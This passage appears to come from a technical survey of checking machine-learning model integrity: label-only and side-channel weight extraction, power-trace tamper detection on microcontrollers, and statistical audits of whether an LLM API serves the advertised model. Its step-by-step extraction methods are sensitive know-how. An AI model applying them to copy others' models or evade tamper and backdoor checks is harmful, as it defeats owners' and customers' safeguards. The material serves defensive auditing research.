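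Distance from the boundary mattered in some cases. On the HELOC data, with a slightly larger network and 200 queries, nearest counterfactuals gave a fidelity of 96%. Counterfactuals designed to survive changes to the model gave 95%, although many were well inside the "approve" region. Counterfactuals generated with an autoencoder, to make them look realistic, gave only 82%. PublicCheck also uses an autoencoder, but it keeps its tests close to the boundary, so they might leak more than these counterfactuals did.

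These experiments probably overstate what 400 integrity tests would reveal about an image classifier. The competitor chose the starting points, knew which counterfactual belonged to which, and also received ordinary labels. The models had two classes and used tables of personal data, which have far fewer inputs than an image. Dissanayake and Dutta's theory suggests that this last difference matters a great deal. For a smoothly curved boundary around a convex region (one without dents), they show that the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to

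n^(−2/(d − 1)),

where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of inputs. To halve the error with 3 inputs, the competitor needs twice as many points. With 21 inputs it takes 1,024 times as many, and with 3,072 inputs the number is out of reach. In their own simulations, the error fell faster than the formula predicts. The formula also averages over all possible inputs, most of which look like noise when the inputs are images, so a competitor who only cares about real photographs might do better.

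Boundary points can reveal a simpler model's entire decision boundary. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) reconstructs decision trees, which classify an input by checking a series of conditions, and can certify that the copy always agrees with the original. The owner of such a model should be more careful about revealing boundary points than the owner of a deep network.

### Recovering the weights from labels

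Some attackers try to recover the weights themselves rather than make an approximate copy. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes that earlier researchers regarded returning only labels as a defence against exact copying. Carlini and colleagues then argued that, for networks made of fully connected ReLU layers, the shape of the decision boundary is normally enough to determine the weights, except those of a neuron that has no effect on the boundary.

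Their attack uses the bends in the boundary, and goes roughly like this:

1. Find two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them, until the boundary is located precisely.
2. Measure the direction of the boundary there by finding more boundary points close by.
3. Move along the boundary until it bends, and measure its direction on the other side.
4. Collect many bends and group those caused by the same neuron. The neuron's weights then follow from linear equations, except for their overall sign.
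5. Work out the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active, and go on to the next layer.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the steps on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters, but they did not carry out a complete attack from outside. They assumed that the earlier layers had already been perfectly recovered, computed the boundary's direction from the model itself, and did not count the time needed to group the bends.

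In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Their main advance is in the last step, which works out the signs from bends already collected, without extra queries. The networks classified small greyscale images of digits or clothing and had only 16 neurons in each hidden layer.

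| Network | Bends collected | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

The attack recovered every neuron except those that were active on at most 1% of random inputs. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs rather than pictures. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any numbers as input, and that the model calculates with high precision. At 1,000 queries a second, the smaller attack would take about two months and the larger one more than three years.

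Integrity test inputs would hardly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, most of which presumably went into measuring the boundary's direction in 784 dimensions. A test input gives the attacker a point near the boundary, but finding such a point takes only a few dozen queries.

Attacks of this kind may become faster. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the grouping of bends by several orders of magnitude and extends the method to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, but it does not reduce the number of queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a single neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack, and that finding an input at which it switches gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. To get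 around this, they proposed recovering the missing weights from later layers.

### Who learns something new

Test inputs cannot leak the model to a cloud provider that already has the weights, because the provider can compute the boundary itself.

The leak matters when the owner gives tests to licensees, customers or the public, but many of these people can query the model and so find boundary points without the tests. They take one approved and one refused input, query the midpoint, keep the half in which the label changes, and repeat. Twenty queries locate a boundary point to within about a millionth of the original distance between the inputs. A disclosed test near a two-class boundary therefore saves a customer about 20 queries. Tests at points where many classes tie would take longer to find.

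This weakens the objection by Paul and Zuzak, at least for a small number of tests. The licensee in their scenario has the device and can query it as often as its speed allows, so the owner reveals little more by adding ten tests. The objection is stronger if the owner limits or charges for queries, or publishes a large pool of tests that outsiders can study without using the service.

Tests can also disclose the data they were made from. Anyone who receives a lightly altered photograph as a test sees much of the original. A hospital that builds tests from its patients' scans therefore risks exposing those scans, even if the tests reveal nothing useful about the network.

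### Labels, scores, internal values and weights

Carlini and colleagues rank five kinds of output by how much they help an attacker, from least to most: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the highest few scores, all the scores, and the raw numbers from which the network calculates the scores. Any input can give an equation if the attacker sees scores, but only points near the boundary do if the attacker sees just labels.

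The lender's network gives an applicant with no income and a debt of 1 a score of 0.27, and an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 a score of 0.73. A competitor can undo the last step of the calculation with s = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives s = −0.99 for the first applicant and 0.99 for the second. The weight on debt must therefore be about −0.99 and the weight on income about 1.99, close to the true values of −1 and 2. Two ordinary applicants were enough to estimate both weights, even with scores rounded to two decimals. Labels alone could have revealed only the ratio of the two weights.

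The next table compares what it takes to find one flat boundary between two classes of 32 by 32 colour images.

| What the competitor receives | What each item gives | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for inputs of their choice | an inequality | about 61,000, by repeated halving |
| Points on the boundary | an equation | 3,072 |
| The nearest boundary point and its starting point | direction and position | 1 |
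| Exact scores for ordinary inputs | an equation | 3,073 |
| The weights | the whole model | none |

Internal values reveal more than final scores because they let the competitor analyze each layer separately. If the competitor can see a layer's inputs and its outputs before ReLU, each input gives one equation for every neuron. For a first layer with 3,072 inputs, 3,073 suitable images would reveal all the weights, regardless of the number of neurons. Short fingerprints of the activations reveal less, and how much less depends on how much of the original vector they preserve.

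Exact scores help an attacker copy a deep network, though copying is still hard. Carlini and colleagues explain that attacks using raw outputs can detect a neuron switching on or off anywhere in the input space, because the slope of the output changes suddenly. With labels alone, the attacker can detect only switches that bend the decision boundary. The raw-output attacks they review need 64-bit precision, so rounding the scores would stop those attacks, but a competitor could still train an approximate copy on the rounded scores.

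### Limiting the leak

The safest approach is for the owner to keep the tests secret and run them itself. Then only the provider sees the inputs, and it already has the weights. But customers have to trust the owner to report the result accurately.

Single-use tests, as in PublicCheck, stop a provider from preparing for a repeated query. Each recipient still learns as much about the decision boundary, and recipients can learn more by pooling their tests. If 1,000 users receive the same seven tests, together they know seven points near the boundary, but if each receives seven new ones, they can pool 7,000. An expiry date does not help, because an expired test is still a point near the boundary. An owner who wants single-use tests should limit how many it releases for each version of the model, or vet the people who receive them.

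A trusted intermediary can avoid this conflict by running the tests itself and telling the user only whether the model passed. Each test can then be new, and the user learns almost nothing about the boundary. PublicCheck's server instead hands the tests to users. If the server kept the tests, users would have to trust it to run them as well as build them. The server would also have to query the model through ordinary customer accounts, because a provider that recognised it could answer its queries with the intact model and everyone else's with the altered one.

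A builder who uses only the model's labels can make tests without seeing the weights. Whoever receives the tests can still learn about the decision boundary, since a boundary point gives the same equation however the builder found it. But the tests cannot reveal anything about the model that someone with the same label access could not have discovered. PublicCheck comes close to this approach, although its usual search also needs the reference model's scores.

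The owner could also limit the number of queries, which makes it harder to find boundary points independently. This works well against attacks that need billions of queries, but much less well against approximate copying. *SoK* argues that a defence based only on detecting high query volumes becomes less convincing as attacks need fewer queries.

Finally, the verifier can use ordinary inputs instead of ones chosen to lie near the boundary. A check with 459 ordinary inputs gives a competitor only 459 inequalities, mostly from points far from the boundary. The owner could publish these inputs without revealing much about the model, but a provider could then prepare for them.

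## Can a user check a model without the owner's help?

A user who has the device can check the model by measuring how much power the device draws. Paul and Zuzak designed their method, Michscan, for a licensee with a sealed neural network on a *microcontroller*, a small chip that combines a processor and memory. The owner supplies neither the weights nor any test inputs, but the licensee can still send inputs to the device and put a resistor in its supply line to measure the power.

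### Why changed weights alter the power draw

A processor draws extra current when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so its power draw depends on the numbers it handles. Suppose the lender's network multiplies an income of 1 by its weight of 2. In a 32-bit format, the product contains a single 1 among its 32 bits. If someone lowers the weight to 1.8, the product contains nineteen 1s, so the processor handles a different pattern of bits even if the applicant gets the same label.

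Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, measured this effect on the same family of chip that Paul and Zuzak used. At the five moments they selected, the correlation between the power signal and the number of 1s in a product had an absolute value of 0.74 to 0.93. The noise in a single measurement was two to three times as large as the effect of one extra 1, so a difference of one bit is hard to see at any single moment, but a difference of eighteen should stand out.

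Unlike a label-only check, a power check can detect a change that affects no answers. The processor handles a trojan's altered weights even when the trigger is absent, so the verifier doesn't need to know the trigger. Even the applicant with no income might help reveal the tampering. The altered weight multiplied by her income is zero, as it was before the tampering, but the processor may still have to fetch that weight from memory.

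### From 500 traces to a verdict

A *trace* is a record of the voltage across the resistor during a calculation. Michscan compares traces by their Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two curves rise and fall together. The procedure has two stages, one before the device goes into use and one while it is running:

1. In a trusted setting, the licensee picks any input, runs it 500 times and records 500 traces.
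2. The licensee looks for the frequency at which the chip's activity shows up in every trace. In the experiment this was 225 kHz. A band-pass filter then removes everything more than 1% above or below it.
3. One filtered trace, chosen at random, becomes the template. The correlations of the other 499 with the template form the benign sample.
4. Later, the licensee runs the same input at least five times, filters the new traces and correlates each with the template.
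5. A Mann-Whitney test compares the new correlations with the benign sample. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the licensee treats the model as changed.

The input has to stay the same because a different input would also change the power draw. The traces also have to line up in time. After such a narrow filter, each trace is close to a plain wave, and shifting a 225 kHz wave by only about 1.1 microseconds reduces its correlation with the original from 1 to 0. In the experiment, trigger signals marked the start and end of each layer. A licensee with a sealed program may be unable to add such signals. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the right moment from recognisable patterns in the trace instead, but they got their results with the trigger signals.

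### How strong is the evidence from five traces?

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the correlations. It puts the 5 new values and the 499 benign ones in a single ranking and asks how often chance alone would place the new ones so low. If nothing has changed, every set of five positions is equally likely. The number of possible sets is

504 × 503 × 502 × 501 × 500 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 266 billion.

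Only one of these sets puts all five new traces at the bottom, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 4 in a trillion. With only five benign traces, there would be 252 sets and the smallest p-value would be 1 in 252. A licensee who checked every hour and treated that p-value as proof of tampering would get a false alarm about every ten days. The large benign sample adds no work at run time because the licensee records it once.

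The new traces don't all have to rank at the bottom. If each ranked above 20 of the 499 benign traces, the p-value would still be only about 4 in a million. But the software must count the sets exactly. A common shortcut based on the normal distribution cannot give a one-sided p-value below about 6 in 100,000 for these sample sizes, so it would never raise an alarm at the threshold Paul and Zuzak chose.

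They give that threshold both as 10^−5, or 1 in 100,000, and as 10^−5 percent, or 1 in 10 million. Five traces can reach either one, but the difference matters to someone with many devices. Suppose a company checks a million sensors and catches all ten that somebody has altered. At 1 in 100,000, about ten intact sensors also raise an alarm, so about half the alarms are false. At 1 in 10 million, the company should expect 0.1 false alarms.

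In the same example, the p-value is the probability that an intact model would produce traces at least this unusual. Paul and Zuzak describe it roughly as the probability that the model is intact, which is a different quantity. The chance that a flagged sensor is intact also depends on how common tampering is and how often the check detects it. A large p-value does not show that the model is intact, because the change may be too small to detect with five traces.

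### Results on four small models

Paul and Zuzak tested Michscan on one type of microcontroller running four networks, one for spoken keywords and three for images. They made 100 altered versions of each network for each of three attacks: trojans, poisoning of the last layer, and bit flips affecting four weights in the last layer. Adding 100 cases for each intact network gives 1,600 cases. The paper also gives a total of 3,200, which counts the tests with five and ten traces separately.

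With five traces from the last layer, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered models and raised no false alarms in the 400 intact cases. In a test on a digit classifier, it also detected 300 changes to an earlier layer, 100 of which altered a single bit. Those changes became easier to detect in later layers, so Paul and Zuzak think watching the last layer is enough.

No false alarms in 400 cases is a good result, but 400 cases are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000. Even if the cases were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. At the top of that range, a device that checked itself every hour would raise about 66 false alarms a year.

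The results with three traces are harder to believe. The table shows how many cases out of 100 Michscan flagged.

| Network | Trojan | Poisoning | Bit flips | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 78 | 43 | 16 | 77 |
| Visual Wake Words (two-class images) | 61 | 52 | 27 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 84 | 77 | 15 | 54 |
| Handwritten digits | 59 | 47 | 9 | 26 |

Paul and Zuzak explain that the test needs at least five traces to be statistically valid. But a small sample should make an exact test miss more changes, not raise more false alarms. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, an intact model should almost never fail, however many traces the verifier uses. Here it failed 26 to 77 times in 100, more often than the models with flipped bits. Something other than the test as described must have produced these figures, which is a reason for others to try to reproduce the perfect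 scores with five traces.

### What the user has to assume

Michscan takes its template from the model as delivered, so it cannot catch a backdoor that was already there. The user can run the test without the owner's help but still has to trust that the delivered model was clean. Paul and Zuzak suggest using signatures and audit trails to establish this, but a signature requires some cooperation from the owner.

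The user also needs physical access to the power supply line. Paul and Zuzak note that cloud customers cannot measure a remote machine's power draw, and suggest that providers could offer suitable sensors. But customers would then have to trust readings from the party under suspicion.

Each device needs its own template, because chips of the same type differ in their power patterns. A company with 1,000 sensors has to calibrate all 1,000 and recalibrate them after every update to the model.

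The hardest assumption to satisfy is that an intact device keeps behaving as it did on the first day. Temperature, other activity on the chip and failing components can all change the power draw, and Michscan cannot tell these changes from tampering. Paul and Zuzak treat the traces as independent because each comes from a separate run. But five runs within a few seconds share the same temperature, so a warm afternoon could lower all five correlations. Recording the 500 benign traces over several days and in varied conditions would probably help.

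An attacker might also try to imitate the original power draw. *Using Power-Anomalies to Counter Evasive* describes malicious programs that shape their power draw to resemble a harmless program's, though this makes them somewhat less efficient. None of the three attacks on Michscan used this method. An attacker who learned the fixed test input could also make the device run the original model for that input alone, if the device had enough memory for both models.

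### Checking every input

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) uses the same kind of measurement to look for inputs that somebody has subtly altered to cause a wrong answer. It checks a single trace of every real input, so it uses a separate template for each class. On two types of microcontroller, Paul and Zuzak report 40 errors in 318,400 cases, all missed attacks.

Those figures don't fit the paper's formula, which divides the distance between the new correlation and the benign average by s/√n, where s is the spread of the benign sample and n is its size. That divisor suits testing whether two averages differ, but a single trace naturally varies by about s. With 100 benign traces, the formula would flag nearly two thirds of ordinary inputs at the paper's threshold. The paper reports no false alarms, which suggests the experiment used a different calculation.

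AdvScan also shows how much the setup matters. On the same model of chip, it filters at 26.25 MHz instead of 225 kHz. Paul and Zuzak recommend recording the benign traces again from time to time as the hardware ages. This is reasonable when the user is looking for strange inputs, but dangerous in an integrity check, because if somebody has already altered the weights, a new template makes the altered model the standard. A user of Michscan should recalibrate only after confirming in some other way that the model is intact, for example by reinstalling it from a signed copy.

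### Larger processors

Power and similar signals can also reveal changes on bigger machines, but less reliably. *PowerAlert* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) proposed checking a whole computer from outside. The computer runs a program that inspects part of its core software, and the power measurement confirms that the program ran.

In *Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations*, Yilmaz and Keromytis checked neural networks on graphics processors using the electromagnetic signals the chips give off. They held a probe behind two Nvidia cards running image classifiers and compared the signals before and after random changes to a chosen share of a layer's units. Adding random noise to the weights changed the signal from the altered layer onwards. Setting weights to zero changed it only around the altered layer, and the check often missed the change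 when they zeroed a small share of a convolutional layer. Even these changes are much coarser than a single flipped bit, which Michscan could detect on a microcontroller.

Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ShadowScope* that a single template works badly on a graphics processor because thousands of calculations overlap. Their order and timing vary from run to run, so traces of the same program don't line up. ShadowScope splits the program into segments, marks the boundaries and compares each segment with its own reference. It reads the processor's built-in counters, which record events such as instructions and memory accesses. Almusaddar and colleagues report detecting up to 100% of four kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate as low as 0% in controlled conditions.

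A licensee with a sealed model could not easily use ShadowScope, because somebody has to add the markers to the program. ShadowScope also checks how the program runs rather than which weights it uses. A network with altered weights but the same architecture executes much the same instructions, so the counters might not change.

### What the traces reveal about the model

If power draw depends on the weights, an attacker can also use it to recover them. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights of small networks from physical signals. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021), in *Leaky Nets*, recovered both weights and inputs on popular microcontrollers. Many of the attacks listed in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) assume that the attacker already knows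 the architecture.

Fillo and colleagues' result is the closest to Michscan's setting. They recovered all 32 bits of a weight in 99% of attempts with 171 traces. But they first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights on the same board, and they recovered only one weight, the first in the first layer of a very small network. Weights in later layers are harder to recover because the attacker doesn't directly choose the inputs to those layers.

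Michscan's own traces probably reveal much less. Fillo and colleagues varied the input, and each new input gave them more information about the weight. Repeating one input 500 times mostly averages out the noise. In Fillo and colleagues' simple model, the traces would then reveal only how many 1s each product contains, which leaves a huge number of possible weights. The owner has more reason to worry about the equipment than about the template, because a licensee who can measure the power draw can also vary the inputs, even if the owner refuses to supply test inputs.

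Large processors leak information about a model's weights, but the leak is hard to exploit. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected signals related to the weights of a language model with about a billion weights, in one case from 100 cm away and through glass. They used 300,000 traces to show that varying a single weight affected the signal. They consider extracting a full model still very difficult, and attacks from a distance not yet practical. Given the number of traces they used, a user would probably struggle to detect one altered weight in such a model from outside.

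Horvath and colleagues say an owner could make extraction harder by mixing random numbers into the calculation or changing the order of its steps. Either defence would probably also interfere with Michscan, which needs an intact model to produce nearly the same trace each time it gets the same input.

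## How can a customer tell which language model an API serves?

An API customer has no access to the machine's power supply and usually sees only text unless the provider agrees to log activations. A single different label can reveal that an image classifier has changed, but a different answer is weaker evidence for a language model, because an unmodified one chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question in different ways.

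The *temperature* setting controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, but this only partly restores exact comparison. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, put one-word questions to 165 models, three times each at temperature zero. Individual providers repeated the same answer in 90.4% of cases, but the figure fell to 84.5% when he pooled each model's providers. *API-TAIL* probed 36 endpoints (an *endpoint* is an address at which a provider serves a model), and six seemed to ignore the requested temperature.

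Honest providers differ in the precision at which they store weights and in how strongly they discourage repetition, and they may put hidden instructions, called a *system prompt*, before the customer's question. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, in which 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. When a request goes through a marketplace or reseller, the company that bills the customer may not be the one running the model.

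A verifier therefore has to compare distributions of answers. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 37, 42 and 57. A single 42 could come from Qwen3-Max or GPT-4o, but a verifier could easily distinguish the two models from 30 answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

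The test by Gao and colleagues, known as MET, collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. It measures how similar two texts are by comparing them position by position, and then computes

average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

Suppose the trusted model always answers 42, while the API answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. If identical answers score 1 and different ones 0, the average score is 1 for two answers from the trusted model, 0.5 for two from the API, and 0.5 for one from each. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For two copies of the same model, the result would be close to zero. A verifier can find out how large a value chance alone could produce by shuffling the trusted model's and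 the API's answers between the two sets many times and recomputing the result each time.

The rank-based uniformity test, or RUT, needs only one API answer per prompt, but the verifier must generate many answers to that prompt with its own copy of the reference model. *API-TAIL* used 100. The verifier scores each answer by how far down its tokens appear in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then ranks the API's answer among the reference model's answers. If the API serves the reference model, every rank is equally likely. Over many prompts, answers from a different model tend to cluster visibly in part of the range.

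Both tests are good at detecting a complete swap. In experiments by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, each distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. But when the researchers added a system prompt without changing the weights, MET rejected the model in 10 of 15 cases and RUT in 8. MET rejected three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space. The tests correctly detected a change in the text, so these rejections are false alarms only for a customer who wants to know about the weights.

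AgentProv, the researchers' own test, gave one false alarm in the same 15 cases. It offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model chooses. A system prompt changes the wording of an answer more easily than it changes the choice of tool. The test takes 1,000 queries and works only for models that can call tools.

### A fingerprint made of single words

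Bruckner's test compares the distributions of one-word answers. He used ten tasks, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or a city, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. He asked most models each of these 40 questions 30 times, and expensive models 15 times. The study collected 326,047 answers and cost $34.44.

For each question, he measured the distance between two models' answers by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, it equals

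½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example with 42 and 37, it is 0.31. The fingerprint distance is the average over all the questions.

To verify an endpoint, a customer first records answers from a trusted endpoint for the claimed model, then accepts the suspect endpoint if the distance between its answers and the recorded ones is below a threshold. Bruckner tested this by splitting each model's answers into two halves and making 165 comparisons between halves from the same model and 27,060 between halves from different models. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. This *equal error rate* rose to 10.6% with eight questions, or about 120 one-word answers, and to 23.3% with one question.

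A real audit would probably do worse, because a customer usually compares one provider with another, while the two halves came from the same mix of providers over the same period. The typical distance was 0.140 between halves, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. When the reference and the suspect were at different providers, the chance that a false claim scored as more distant than a true one fell from 97.1% to 88.0%. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, so the error rates do not apply to them.

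### What an alarm means

Suppose a customer tests 1,000 endpoints with 7.3% errors in both directions, and one endpoint in ten serves a substitute.

| | Endpoints | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 100 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Advertised model | 900 | 65.7 | 834.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 158.4 | 841.6 |

About 59% of the flagged endpoints (92.7 of 158.4) serve a substitute. If one in a hundred of all endpoints served a substitute, about 11% of the flagged ones would. A pass is more informative than a flag in this example, since fewer than 1% of the endpoints that pass serve a substitute.

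A second audit would raise the 59% to about 95% if its errors were independent of the first audit's. But a hidden system prompt or an unusual serving setup would probably cause the same false alarm again, so a different kind of test is more useful than a repeat. A customer who plans to accuse a provider can also choose a stricter threshold and accept more missed substitutes.

### Scoring the text with the open weights

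If the advertised model's weights are public, a verifier can compute how likely that model was to produce each answer. *API-TAIL* uses these likelihoods to look for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

The verifier feeds a returned answer through its own copy of the model, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The *surprisal* of the token that actually appears is s = −log(probability). The average surprisal the model would produce at that position is the entropy H, and its variance is σ². Adding up over the whole answer gives

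z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

which measures how many standard deviations more surprising the answer is than a typical one. An answer with z above 3 counts as atypical.

If a model always chooses between a common token with probability 90% and a rare one with probability 10%, a 30-token answer should contain three rare tokens on average. An answer with nine has z = 3.65, so it is atypical. But if an honest provider runs the model at temperature 1.5 instead of 1, the rare token's probability rises to about 19%, and a verifier who assumed a temperature of 1 would count about 38 of 200 honest answers as atypical.

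*API-TAIL* therefore estimates the temperature from the answers, choosing the value that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. In the example, fewer than one honest answer in 200 would then be atypical. A different temperature shifts all the answers together, so this adjustment corrects for it. A substitute model that produces a tenth of the answers barely changes the estimate, and its answers still stand out.

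Finally, the verifier decides how many atypical answers should raise an alarm. It generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 configurations, which vary in temperature, repetition penalty, precision and system prompt. For each configuration, it finds the count that at most 5% of honest audits exceed, and it uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models in the study, at least 8 of 200 answers had to be atypical to raise an alarm.

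The researchers tested this on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B. They simulated 4,000 audits of 200 requests for each endpoint, with answers of up to 30 tokens and of up to 400. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. The next table shows how often the audit detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to a substitute.

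| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
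| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. About 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and on short Qwen answers, roughly two in five of those 20 must look atypical to raise an alarm. However, a previous release often writes text that is likely under the newer model. On long answers from the developer's platform, the audit detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests or with a quarter of the traffic replaced.

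The researchers' own versions of MET and RUT, with thresholds broad enough to cover the same honest configurations, never detected the main substitute at a 10% share in short answers. These tests are better suited to detecting complete swaps.

The results depend on what the researchers counted as honest. They judged this from documentation, listings and a short probe, so nobody knows for certain that all 26 endpoints served the right model. When they removed repetition penalties from the list of allowed configurations, the audit flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time. With the penalties included, it still flagged an endpoint with a documented system prompt in 79% of audits of short answers and 99% of audits of long ones.

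An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The substitution experiments were simulations that mixed real answers from the substitute models with locally generated answers from the advertised model. A provider that substitutes a model and also uses unusual settings might be easier or harder to detect.

### Estimating the share of substituted answers

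*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents IRIS, an audit that also tests for partial substitution but doesn't need the model's weights. The auditor requests short random strings, such as 16 coin flips, and trains a classifier on those from the trusted endpoint and several candidate substitutes. A string that looks unlike the reference model's output is called a *tell*.

Suppose the reference model produces tells 2% of the time and the substitute 60%. If the provider sends 30% of requests to the substitute, the tell rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%. Eighty queries should then give about 16 tells instead of one or two. The verifier can also work backwards to estimate the share of substituted answers:

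share = (observed rate − reference rate) / (substitute's rate − reference rate).

In simulations with 17 commercial models, IRIS used 80 queries and detected 30% substitution in 85% of cases on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Its estimates of the substituted share were off by about 4 percentage points on average. The 85% average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that IRIS could distinguish well enough. If IRIS failed on all the other pairs, many of which are closely related models, the average would be 68%.

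The number of queries needed depends on how distinctive the tells are. If the reference model almost never produces one, a few tells are enough to detect a substitution, and halving the share of responses that come from the substitute model roughly doubles the queries needed. If both models often produce tells, the verifier has to detect a small rise in a noisy average, and halving that share quadruples the queries needed.

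API-TAIL's headline results are for 10% substitution and IRIS's are for 30%, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. With 25% substitution and 200 requests, API-TAIL detected at least 73% of cases in every setting except the one where it had failed at 10% substitution. IRIS used fewer queries and can identify the substitute and estimate its share. API-TAIL can use ordinary questions, and its researchers tested it for false alarms on many independent providers.

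In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran IRIS on 16 endpoints that served the reference model and got 4 false alarms. When they varied the system prompt, the temperature and the supporting text, IRIS flagged 6 of 30 honest setups and missed 12 of 60 substitutes. They had adapted IRIS to compare it with a test of their own, so IRIS's inventors might have got better results.

One test uses questions about obscure numerical facts that the reference model answers consistently, even if wrongly. Another model is less likely to make the same mistake. In the main experiment, the test detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 intact endpoints. In varied setups, it detected all 60 substitutes, also with no false alarms. In simulations where the substitute handled only some of the requests, the test detected it 95% of the time once its share reached 15% to 55%, depending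 on the model.

### Prompts that react to small changes

These audits mostly look for a different model. An owner may instead want to detect a small edit to the right model, such as a backdoor, which might not change the random numbers it generates or the obscure facts it recalls. To detect tampering with language models in the cloud, *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues) use test inputs chosen for their sensitivity to changes in the model.

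Hu and colleagues point out that earlier tamper checks expect stable outputs, so their method, RESF, uses a statistical test instead of comparing single answers. With an ideal prompt, tampering changes the output distribution from p to a very different p′. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), is a common measure of this change, but the owner does not know p′ in advance. RESF instead uses the length of the gradient of the output's entropy with respect to the weights, which the owner can compute from the reference model alone. When this gradient is long, a small change to the weights can greatly change how uncertain the model is about its answer.

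This resembles the search by He and colleagues for sensitive images, but it tends to select different inputs. Entropy peaks when all outcomes are equally likely, and its gradient there is zero, so an exact tie would get the lowest possible value. Suppose the lender's network chose randomly between "approve" and "refuse" according to its scores. Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the entropy would be most sensitive at an "approve" score of about 0.82 or 0.18. The label-only tests for image classifiers instead use inputs with scores as near as possible to 0.5.

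The model's owner, or anyone if the weights are open, has to build the test, because computing the gradient requires the weights. A verifier can then run it using only the text the API returns, but must send each prompt repeatedly to detect a shift in the distribution of responses.

### How often commercial endpoints deviate

Several groups have measured how often real endpoints differ from a reference or from each other.

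| Study | Comparison | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama endpoints with Meta's weights | 11 of 31 |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | resellers' endpoints with the models they claimed | 11 of 24 |
| Fang and colleagues | resellers' endpoints with reference endpoints | 7 of 28 |
| Bruckner | pairs of providers serving the same model | 10 of 34 |
| *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | pairs of providers serving the same model | 14 of 15 |

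These rates depend heavily on the test and are not estimates of fraud. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared nine endpoints with local copies of the models the providers claimed to serve. MET flagged eight endpoints, RUT seven and AgentProv two, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

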